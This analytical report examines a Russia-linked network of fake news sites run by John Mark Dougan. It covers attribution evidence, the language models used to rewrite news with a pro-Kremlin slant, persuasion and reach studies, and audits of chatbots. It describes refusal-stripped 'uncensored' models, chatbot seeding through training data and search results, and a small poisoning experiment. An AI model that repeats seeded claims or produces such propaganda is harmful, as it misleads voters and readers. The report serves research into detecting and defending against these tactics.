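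Several sites in Dougan's network used a commercial page design and kept its sample masthead, "The World Times". This is weak evidence that the sites are connected, since anyone can buy the design and forget to change the name. A shared server is stronger evidence, but some hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers at one IP address. Researchers therefore look for several matches at once, such as 35 sites registered on the same day, put on the same server and filled with the same kind of news.

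Matches like these can show that one person or team set up a group of sites, but not who wrote the stories or paid for the server. They lead to a named person only if he also used the server for something of his own.

Similar articles can also link sites to one another. *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* describes at least 95 German sites that gnidaproject found with CORRECTIV and NewsGuard. Their domain names followed the pattern of an earlier American group. The sites carried mostly the same material, which an AI had rewritten separately for each one, so a single report became dozens of articles.

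CORRECTIV later counted 102 German sites, according to VSquare, while Recorded Future counted 94. Such counts normally differ slightly because researchers stop looking at different dates and treat doubtful cases differently.

### The first counts in 2024

Recorded Future noticed the network in early March 2024 and published its findings on 9 May in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. The company suspected that the network operated from Russia and thought it "likely" to be aligned with the government. The sites copied articles from mainstream news outlets and used language models to translate them and add a political slant. They published 19,000 posts in a single month, according to The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024). Some of the stories were false. Computing's *Russian network found using genAI to spread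 disinformation* cites a claim that the British government had outlawed Islam.

At that point, the evidence against Dougan was mainly the technical ties to DC Weekly. Recorded Future also noted his response to The New York Times, in which he said he owned the newer domains but denied they were part of a Russian operation. If this was the reply that DC Weekly ran under the byline Jessica Devlin, it is weaker evidence than an admission under his own name.

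Despite the publicity, the network registered 120 new domains between 10 and 12 May, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. The New York Times reported 103. Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 invented journalists across these sites, or over eight per site. The network had also begun to copy mostly from conservative American outlets, such as Breitbart and the New York Post, and from the Russian state outlets TASS and RT.

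### More than 300 sites in 2025

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) is the fullest outside survey of the network. It covers at least 200 sites the company found after January 2025, as well as the 94 German sites it had reported that February.

| Target | New sites | What they posed as |
|---|---|---|
| France | 142 | News outlets, including the public broadcaster France Télévisions |
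| Germany | 94 | News outlets |
| United States | 35 | Mostly local news outlets |
| Several countries | 9 | An invented fact-checking organisation called Truefact |
| Canada | 2 | A Toronto newspaper and an Alberta independence movement |
| Other | 12 | Among others, Armenia's Green Party and a parody of NewsGuard |

These figures add up to 294, which the company rounds up to "over 300" because several of them are minimums. But not every address is a separate outlet. More than 35 of the French addresses are mirrors, which are copies of one site hosted at another site's address to keep the articles online if the first address goes down. The "other" group includes login pages for what look like Dougan's own software projects. The list probably contains closer to 250 distinct fake outlets.

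The Truefact sites published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had never used before. A language model makes this easy because the operator doesn't need to be able to read them. Other stories attacked the leaders of Moldova and Armenia before elections there. One claimed that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille with French aid money.

By September, only six of the 35 American sites had carried one of the network's invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, with sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep such sites in reserve until they need somewhere to publish a fabrication, which fits how Storm-1516 uses them.

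### Why "very likely" Dougan

Recorded Future uses the probability terms of American intelligence agencies, in which "very likely" means a chance of 80% to 95%. Its best evidence against Dougan comes from a server in Russia, where it found Truefact's German edition, an older fake news site called Clear Story, and several projects that it says are "almost certainly" Dougan's, all at one address. In March 2025, one of those projects had a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people run on their own server to chat with a language model.

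Truefact's African edition was on a different server, which also held the 35 American sites. This links the American sites to Truefact, which is linked to Dougan's server. It is good evidence of a link to Dougan, though somebody else could have run Truefact and rented space from him.

The link is less direct for the French sites. None of the server addresses that Recorded Future lists for them match those it lists for Truefact or the American sites. Two Truefact editions started as copies of sites that the network had used during France's 2024 election, but this connection depends on the earlier attribution being right.

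Recorded Future's report cites The Washington Post and the US Treasury for the GRU's role, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the Post's documents.

### What the program published by mistake

Since nobody checked most of the articles, the program sometimes published comments addressed to the model's user. In June 2025 Silver City News, one of the American sites, ran an "exclusive" about leaked NATO reports of a coming Russian attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

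A note like this is very strong evidence that a model handled the article. It also shows that the operators had models rewrite some of their exclusives as well as ordinary news. But it doesn't identify the model, and articles without such a note may also have come from a model.

Recorded Future used another mistake to narrow down which model Dougan was using. In February 2025, a site called Bayou City News published a model's reply that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. A month earlier, at a round table in Moscow, Dougan had complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked TASS for articles to retrain Western models on. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a cutoff close to the one in the reply and considered two popular modified versions, Dolphin and Lexi, the most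 likely candidates.

The evidence for Llama is good because Dougan mentioned it himself. The choice of Dolphin and Lexi is closer to a guess, because models often give the wrong knowledge cutoff and the company picked these two versions partly because many people download them. The company also calls the underlying model Llama 3.1, but the March 2023 cutoff it gives belongs to the smaller version of the original Llama 3, on which Dolphin and Lexi are built.

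Footage from Dougan's June 2025 interview with French television showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. This supports the claim that he ran models on his own machines, but it doesn't show which models he used, since Ollama runs Qwen and many others as well as Llama.

### Reconstructing the instructions

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from the published text alone how the websites' articles were produced. They collected 2,646 French articles dating from December 2024 to December 2025 from 84 websites, and named the collection PROPAGIA. The websites came from lists published by Recorded Future and by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

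The articles are probably from Dougan's network, but the paper doesn't establish this and never mentions him. It relies on the two lists, and the French sites have the less direct link to his server. The articles don't include the English ones for American readers that made the archive newsworthy.

The researchers compared PROPAGIA with 2,385 articles by human journalists from the publisher of the newspaper Ouest-France. They then used a language model to search PROPAGIA for traces of AI use and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. The traces included a model's comments on its instructions or source material (115 articles), a model's claims to be some kind of expert (81 articles, mostly on a single site), and stray English (42 articles).

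These counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgment. Some of the stray English may not come from a language model. One of the paper's examples, an invitation to "get the latest posts sent to your email", is standard wording in a WordPress subscription box.

Researchers found an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell that began with the model's checklist of whether it had followed each of ten instructions. According to the checklist, it had rewritten the source in French, removed the names of other media, condemned President Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and praised Vladimir Putin. An instruction about France's economic problems was marked as not applicable, with a note that some economic criticism had been included anyway. The article itself is muddled. It repeats rumours about a global conspiracy, denounces conspiracy theories and compliments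 Putin on his clear-sightedness.

One checklist can't show that every site used the same instructions, so the researchers looked for the instructions' effects across the whole collection. On average, 11% of the sentences in a PROPAGIA article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles. The propaganda was also more opinionated and more negative, especially towards the end. About 10% of PROPAGIA articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, four times the newspaper figure.

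This fits the checklist, but it could have other explanations. A model that shortens a news report will probably drop quotations even if nobody tells it to hide the source. As Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also mixes several differences: human against machine, newspaper against propaganda, and 12 sources against 84. The measure of repeated text probably misses most of the recycling, because a model that rewrites a report separately for each site leaves few identical sentences.

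The PROPAGIA articles average about 250 tokens. If Dougan's American articles were as short, one rewrite at Claude Sonnet's prices would cost about one cent, which makes his figure of 53 cents even harder to explain.

### Identifying a model by its edits

The researchers tested the Llama theory with a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a language model makes fewer changes when rewriting AI text than when rewriting human text, because AI text already resembles what the model would have produced. If Llama wrote the propaganda, it should therefore change the propaganda less than the newspaper articles when rewriting both.

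The researchers asked each model to rewrite every article seven times, with slightly different requests such as "Polish this text in French". They then counted the single-character changes needed to turn the original into the rewrite and calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

For example, if both versions have 1,500 characters and differ by 450 changes, the score is 1 − 450/1,500 = 0.7. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

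The researchers tested seven models. Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi all changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. So did Mistral, a French open-weight model, and Zephyr, which is built on it. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

Mistral, which nobody had suspected, gave the strongest result. The operators may have used Mistral as well as Llama, or the two model families may write in similar ways. The result is therefore compatible with Llama but does not establish a match. The effect was also small. The collection an article came from accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, so the method could detect a difference across thousands of articles but would be nearly useless on a single one.

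The test provides almost no evidence about the models in the archive. The researchers didn't test Claude, and the Qwen model they tested was a small one from 2024. Dougan may have used a much later version, or started using Qwen only after the last PROPAGIA article appeared. Testing more models would have been slow, since each one took an average of 95 hours on a high-end graphics chip.

### From OpenAI to Claude and Qwen

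Outside observers inferred which model the network used first. Linvill, Warren and colleagues, in a later study of DC Weekly's output and persuasiveness, date the site's use of an OpenAI model to 2023. The Economist also reported in May 2024 that the network's model was "likely" one of OpenAI's, and that some articles contained visible instructions to it.

Dougan's move to his own server is better supported than his use of Llama. The Post's documents cover the server, while the evidence for Llama comes from Dougan's remarks and Recorded Future's interpretation of the mistakes. His use of Mistral is only a possibility. The evidence that he used Claude and Qwen comes from the archive.

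These steps may well overlap, because Dougan could have run several models at once. A mistake in an article shows that he was using a model on that day, but not when he started or stopped using it.

The published mistakes suggest that one reason Dougan returned to a hosted American model was that the altered Llama did not always follow instructions. His program needed each article in JSON, a format that lets software separate the headline from the text, but the model sometimes returned a request for clarification instead. Removing a model's refusals can cause this kind of failure.

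### How the inferences compare with the archive

The program Bernhard describes and the payment records Hock reports support the researchers' main conclusion, that Dougan ran the sites. The researchers could not have learned of the payments from server records.

The archive also changes what is known about which models Dougan used. In September 2025, Recorded Future thought he was "very likely" using his own uncensored models instead of commercial services. That may have been correct at the time, but anyone who relied on it in 2026 would have wrongly concluded that American AI companies could no longer cut him off.

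Recorded Future counted 19,000 articles in one month of 2024, nearly as many as the 20,000 that Dougan's dashboard shows in total. The dashboard therefore probably covers a short period or only some of the sites, and its total is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of everything he published. The network reached the rate Recorded Future measured before it registered the 120 new domains. That makes 43,000 articles a month more believable than it would seem from the dashboard alone, though it is still unclear whether he ever published that many.

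Research groups began following the sites in August 2023, but the officer was already sending Dougan proof of payment for fake news sites in 2022. The researchers had little chance of identifying Claude from the articles. Their best evidence came from models that failed to follow instructions, and even in PROPAGIA the search found traces in only about one article in eleven. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, so an improvement in Dougan's tools could easily have made it look as though he had stopped using AI.

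## Whether people read and believed the articles

Researchers have a fairly good count of the articles Dougan's program published, a much rougher idea of how many people saw the stories, and almost no direct evidence that the stories changed minds. The program could publish thousands of articles that almost nobody read, and a false story could reach millions of people without changing what many of them thought. Even so, news coverage often infers views from the number of articles, and influence on voters from the number of views.

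### What a view counts

NewsGuard's *Details of Burgeoning Network of Kremlin Propagandist* (2024) described a network of 167 websites. That year NewsGuard counted nearly 8,000 citations of the network's stories, with 37 million views. Researchers usually get such figures by searching for posts and articles that repeat a false story, then adding up the view counts shown on social media platforms.

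A view of a post generally means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. The person may have scrolled past it, may have seen the same story several times, and may live in a country the story wasn't meant for. Few people who see a post open the article it links to. If one view in 100 led someone to open an article, 37 million views would mean that articles were opened 370,000 times, or about 2,200 times for each of the 167 sites. The one in 100 is only a guess, and the sites' visitor logs would give a much better estimate.

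Later totals are larger, but they are for all of Storm-1516, so they include videos and posts that never involved one of Dougan's sites. In spring 2025 NewsGuard reported that invented scandals about France had drawn 55 million views on social media. That September it counted 17 million views on X for a campaign against Moldova's government before an election. In early 2026 it reported that 30 false claims about France and Germany had reached "hundreds of millions of viewers".

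These totals are poor evidence about voters in the target countries. Moldova has about 2.4 million people, so 17 million views would be seven per resident, on a platform that few Moldovans use. Most of those views must have come from elsewhere or from the same people repeatedly. France and Germany together have about 150 million people, so "hundreds of millions of viewers" can't mean that many separate people in the two countries, and almost certainly means views.

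Some views come from bots. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using large numbers of bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The campaign was Matryoshka, a different Russian operation from Storm-1516, as Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) notes. The report shows that a Russian campaign can inflate the number outsiders most often use to measure its success, but it doesn't show that anyone did this for Dougan's stories.

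### Where the views came from

A few posts from accounts with many followers can produce a large part of a story's total views. When the false story about Olena Zelenska's shopping at Cartier spread in 2023, a post about it by an X account called Megatron_ron got a million views and 10,000 reposts, according to Linvill and Warren. A Russian-language TikTok account's post got more than 1.5 million views and 15,000 likes. Together with the Lord Bebo thread, these posts got about 3.25 million views, equal to 9% of the 37 million that NewsGuard counted for the whole network. Few Americans could have understood the TikTok post, which had the most views of the three.

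The mass-produced articles seem to have had almost no audience on social media. Recorded Future found no posts mentioning 29 of the network's 35 new American sites. People could still have found those sites through a search engine, but new sites with few links to them usually rank poorly.

There were also far fewer campaigns than articles. The French agency VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, while Dougan's sites published thousands of articles a month for part of that period. The views in NewsGuard's totals come from stories like those in the 77 operations, which were invented, usually staged on video, and then pushed towards influencers.

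The sites made staged videos look like news, and DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories this way. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated its claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. But one convincing site with a few hundred articles could have done this about as well as 45 sites with 20,000.

Russia's 2016 campaign is another reason not to judge how many people Dougan reached by how much he published. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2025 study, reports that the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that employed the paid commenters, had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Dougan's claimed rate of 43,000 articles a month is about 10,000 a week,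 ten times the agency's output. But the agency posted on Facebook, which people were already using, while Dougan's articles are on websites that people have to visit. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2016 campaign had much effect, even with an estimated audience of 126 million.

### The 2026 midterms

Two videos, probably made by Storm-1516, appeared in the last weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. One imitated a newscast and used the name and photograph of a former intern to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The other showed a supposed former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, speaking to the camera. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Linvill linked the videos to Storm-1516 partly because the accounts sharing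 them had shared its earlier material.

X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online a week before the election, some with hundreds of shares. The removed posts may have had more. By comparison, users shared the Cartier story in English more than 20,000 times on X. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the video about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake".

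The more prominent videos were AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities, which attacked Democrats on X from early September. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia was behind an online campaign to discredit candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026). But the bots were inflating these clips' view counts, so the counts are especially poor evidence of a real audience. The clips weren't Dougan's. His messages in the archive end in June, so they can't show whether he worked on the videos about Brown and Talarico.

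Surveys of belief don't measure how many people got a false belief from Russia. Just before the midterms, a NewsGuard poll found that 54% of Americans believed at least one false claim about rigged elections, but American politicians and commentators have made such claims for years. To measure Russia's share, a researcher would need to know who had seen the Russian material and compare them with similar people who had not.

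### What changed when DC Weekly began using AI

The best study of Dougan's articles is *Generative propaganda* (2025), which examines DC Weekly. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren downloaded almost everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles dated from April to November of that year.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. It sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. The sources also changed, to mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from 20 September carried a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

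After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers compared the new rate with the site's busier months, because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They also found a sudden jump using a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for one at a particular date.

The jump is real, but AI may not be its only cause. Dougan could have got more money or rewritten his software at the same time, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out such changes. AI probably helped by giving the site more material to use rather than by writing faster, since a program can copy an article more quickly than a model can rewrite one. A model could add an anti-Ukraine slant to a Fox News report that lacked one, or translate a Russian report for American readers. The site also had a model score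 candidate stories for importance, which may have saved time choosing them.

The study's evidence for a wider range of topics is weaker. The researchers used software that sorts words into topics according to which ones tend to appear together, set it to find 28 topics, and calculated how evenly each article was spread across them. The measure is called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split equally between two topics scores 0.69. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose for every number of topics tested, from 4 to 48.

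However, this averages the scores of individual articles, so it measures how much a typical article mixes topics. A site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would score 0 if each article covered only one topic. The higher average could mean that DC Weekly covered more topics, or only that GPT-3 wrote less focused articles.

A second test used another language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well certain statements fitted each article. It compared articles from June and October 2023.

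| Statement | June, before AI | October, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would have increased international news on almost any site. The researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found more coverage of guns and crime. The change of sources could explain much of the remaining shift, since a site that starts rewriting Fox News articles will cover crime more, as Fox does. Wack and colleagues accept that the new mix of topics may have been unintentional.

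### Whether the articles persuaded people in a survey

The same study tested whether the AI articles were less convincing than the copied ones. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine so that the change of topics would not distort the comparison. They recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party, through Prolific, an online survey service. They dropped eight people who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880.

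The researchers had agreed on the main claim of each article beforehand. After reading, participants rated their agreement with it and the website's credibility, both from 1 to 5. Reading an article from either period raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were no less willing to share the AI articles.

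Respondents rated the two sets of articles about equally credible. The estimated difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.05 points on the original five-point scale, with a p-value of 0.513. The estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the survey is good evidence against a large difference in credibility for these 20 articles. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of others because, with only ten articles from each period, one unusually convincing or clumsy article could noticeably change the result. The reported uncertainty accounts for differences between respondents but apparently not for the choice of articles.

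The survey compared AI text with propaganda that people had written for The Gateway Pundit and RT. AI let the site publish more without losing persuasiveness, but there is no sign that it made any single article more persuasive. Most of the randomly chosen articles were probably ordinary slanted news, since DC Weekly published mostly that, so the survey provides little evidence about how many people believed the stories about the yachts or the Cartier receipt.

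Its measure of persuasion came from an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They gave 8,221 Americans either real articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran, or GPT-3 articles making the same claims. About 24% of people agreed with a claim without reading anything, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read the GPT-3 version. The GPT-3 articles were more persuasive when a person improved the prompts or removed the worst articles.

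GPT-3 is very old compared with the Claude and Qwen models available in 2026. The 2025 election study tested 13 models, old and new, with 2,200 requests for disinformation aimed at British voters, and most of the models largely complied. In its experiments with 2,340 people, text from almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time. This helps someone running a fake newspaper, but readers can think a person wrote an article and still disagree with it.

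Language models may be more persuasive in conversation than in articles. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed research in which talking to a chatbot shifted voters' preferences between candidates. In one experiment by David Rand and his colleagues, with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This result can't be applied to Dougan's articles, because they were the same for every reader, while a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections.

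### Why a survey overstates the effect

Asking people about an article's main claim right after they read it measures persuasion at its strongest. Survey participants are paid to read the article, and researchers discard those who don't pay attention. Online, most people never open it. Those who do often follow a link from someone they already agree with, so they may have held the opinion beforehand. They may also see a fact-check within hours or forget the article within days.

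As a rough estimate, if the hypothetical 370,000 readings were all by different people, and each article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, as GPT-3's text did in Goldstein's experiment, about 70,000 people would have agreed with a claim they otherwise wouldn't have. They would be spread across several countries and many claims, and some would soon have changed their minds back. The estimate may be too low if many people were misled by a headline or short video in a post without opening the article.

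It could also be too low if a few readers matter much more than the rest. The yacht story reached members of Congress while they were debating aid to Ukraine, and a legislator who repeats a claim gives it a new audience and some authority. This is the strongest case for real influence, but it is unclear whether the story changed any votes. Congress approved a large aid package in April 2024, and many of the members who opposed it had objected to the cost long before the story appeared.

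### Do propagandists exaggerate their own success?

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Russian operators mislead their own sponsors about how much they achieve. He drew on files leaked from the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, a campaign that built copies of well-known Western news sites. A contractor needs evidence of success to keep its funding, and because changes in opinion are hard to demonstrate, the agency could present alarmed Western press articles exposing its work as an achievement.

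Outside evidence on Doppelganger fits this argument. According to CyberScoop, Meta in 2023 called Doppelganger the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017, but also reported that the operation's fake news outlets had not had "much amplification by authentic audiences" on Meta's platforms. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 newer files from the agency, which include even bigger plans for a network of reference sites, media outlets and phony think tanks aimed at readers and chatbots. These proposals indicate what the agency wanted to sell, but they are poor evidence of what it built or whether anyone used it.

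Dougan was poor, according to Lyndell, which gave him a similar reason to exaggerate. He boasted to his FSB contact that Tulsi Gabbard had confirmed his biolabs findings, which fits Rid's argument. Gabbard's office could have reached its position without having heard of Dougan, since many others promoted the same theory.

But Rid's argument applies less well to Storm-1516 than to Doppelganger. Researchers outside Russia traced the Cartier and yacht stories through public posts and found real people sharing them in large numbers, without relying on anything Dougan or the GRU wrote about their own work. An operator can exaggerate the results of a campaign that still has some effect.

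Bernhard reports that Storm-1516 has a reputation as one of Russia's most effective campaigns. That is reasonable if "effective" means getting false stories in front of people, which it did far better than Doppelganger's fake newspapers did on Facebook. There is no comparable evidence that it changed votes. After the 2024 presidential election, NPR (2024) reported no indication so far that Russian, Iranian or Chinese efforts had swayed the results. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treated the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

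Whether the false stories changed votes may remain unknown for a long time, because a small effect would be very hard to detect. If they changed the vote of one person in 1,000, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect it, because its margin of error is about three percentage points. An effect of that size could still decide a very close race.

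## Whether chatbots repeat the network's claims

Dougan's fake newspapers have published thousands of articles that nobody reads, but their claims may still reach people if chatbots repeat them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rumour gets a short answer and may never open the pages it is based on. Publishing text so that chatbots will repeat its claims is chatbot seeding, which many researchers call "LLM grooming".

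### What Dougan said in Moscow

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes Dougan as telling a Moscow round table on 27 January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". At the same event, he complained about the lack of good models for amplifying Russian news.

gnidaproject, in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, writes that the speech sounded almost like a business pitch. Dougan claimed to have more than 150 sites of AI-written news with over 40 million readers, and a server at home that wrote almost 90,000 articles a month. He also told the audience that mainstream chatbots had picked up his stories, and complained about his small budget.

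His figures should be treated with caution because he was promoting his own work. The 40 million readers appear to be NewsGuard's 37 million views, rounded up, and those were views of social media posts. Almost 90,000 articles a month would mean about two a minute, twice the rate in his later prompt. He based his claim about chatbots on a NewsGuard audit that warned about his work, and used it as advertising.

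At the end of the recorded pitch, Sergey Demensky, a board member of the broadcaster TV BRICS, expressed interest in the technology. Two days later, somebody registered the domains of the 35 new American sites within minutes of one another, but gnidaproject could not tell whether Dougan had reached a deal with anyone.

NewsGuard found signs of such efforts in the archive, which suggests that he meant what he said. But the best way to find out whether he succeeded is to test the chatbots.

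### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can pick up a false claim when its developer trains the underlying model. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive that gathers roughly 2 billion web pages a month, and filter out duplicates and poor-quality pages. Each remaining text shifts the model's weights slightly, and a claim that is repeated often enough can appear in an answer without any source. This process is slow because an article can only affect models that developers train after it is published.

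False claims can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through web search than through training. A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into queries for a search engine, adds text from some of the results to its prompt, and writes an answer from them. A fake article can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it. The developer can also block the site, whereas nobody can delete one article from a finished model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes full retraining as the only remedy, but developers can also train a finished model to reject a particular claim.

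Nearly all current audits test chatbots that can search the web, so they measure retrieval. Training also affects the results, because it influences how likely a model is to repeat claims from the pages it finds.

### Whether propaganda gets into the models

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for propaganda, focusing on the Pravda network. Pravda's nearly 300 sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network is separate from Dougan's and far bigger. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Pravda published 6.3 million articles in 2025. That is about 525,000 a month, or about 12 times the rate in Dougan's prompt.

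Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up one page in 50,000. On an obscure subject, however, they could be a large share of a model's training text.

To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab tested a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet trained as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original wording. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, one of Dougan's favourite subjects. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

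The same method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelganger campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or each article may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it. The model's training data ended in December 2023, so the test couldn't show whether newer models had learned Pravda's articles.

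A model that can recite RT's coverage of biological laboratories may still reject the claim when a user asks about it, since its training data probably also included articles debunking the story. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model, but those documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about a war described in thousands of other texts is likely to be much harder.

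An Estonian benchmark from June 2026 comes closer to testing what chatbots have learned. According to gentic.news, models had to answer 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian without searching the web. Another AI model, calibrated against human experts, judged how well they countered Russian propaganda. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that versions of Claude took six of the top ten places. Good models can therefore reject much Russian propaganda from memory, at least when it is familiar.

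Dougan's method may help his stories stay in a chatbot's training data, because simple filters remove exact copies of an article but would miss the reworded versions his program produces. There is no direct evidence that any model learned a false story this way.

### The audit of Dougan's own stories

The only large audit devoted to Dougan's stories dates from June 2024. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories that NewsGuard had linked to his network. Each chatbot gave three answers per story, for a total of 570. Of these, 152 repeated the falsehood outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, and 389 contained no misinformation. NewsGuard's figure of 32% counts both kinds of repetition, and it falls to 27% if the answers with disclaimers are excluded.

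Some chatbots cited the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post, two of the network's fake newspapers, as if they were real local outlets. This is the best evidence that the network's claims have reached chatbot answers, and it shows that a site can influence an answer without many human readers. But the evidence is two and a half years old, and developers have since replaced the models and greatly improved their web search.

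NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites, so bad results for chatbots give those companies a reason to buy it. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it is a good reason to examine which questions NewsGuard asked.

### The dispute over Pravda

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard presented this as a sign that Pravda was deliberately corrupting AI systems, and the figure spread widely.

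Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed with NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The researchers report no funding or competing interests.

A separate test in April 2025 used 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about well-known claims, such as that NATO troops were fighting in Ukraine, and five about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each answered every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, giving 416 answers in total. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

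All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the NewsGuard questions and the questions about obscure details, and none in the 96 answers about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the links were caused by data voids, subjects with so little reliable text that search engines and chatbots use whatever is there. They argue that Pravda is probably not targeting these voids, because it copies material indiscriminately.

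The study is small, as its authors acknowledge, and 416 answers to 13 questions provide much less information than answers to 416 different questions. Its explanation also doesn't rule out seeding, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Their argument about Pravda's indiscriminate copying applies poorly to Storm-1516, which invents its stories. When a campaign makes up a yacht purchase, it creates a data void, because no reliable article about that purchase exists yet.

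Sadeghi describes a similar case. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Several chatbots still repeated the story, because there was hardly anything else to find about a Danish pilot of that name.

This kind of gap may close quickly. Western fact-checks of the Cartier story appeared within five days of the video. But those are the days when people are most likely to see the rumour and ask a chatbot whether it's true.

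Gaps in good sources may last longer for local news and in less widely used languages. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that American election rules can vary by county and change between elections, so a chatbot may have few good sources for a particular place. Dougan's fake local newspapers could fill that gap, although most of their articles were rewritten national news. His Swahili site is another possible example, but gnidaproject saw no campaign that used it.

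### Two tests with very different results

In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard published a reassuring test of chatbots. Two months later the Global Disinformation Index published an alarming one.

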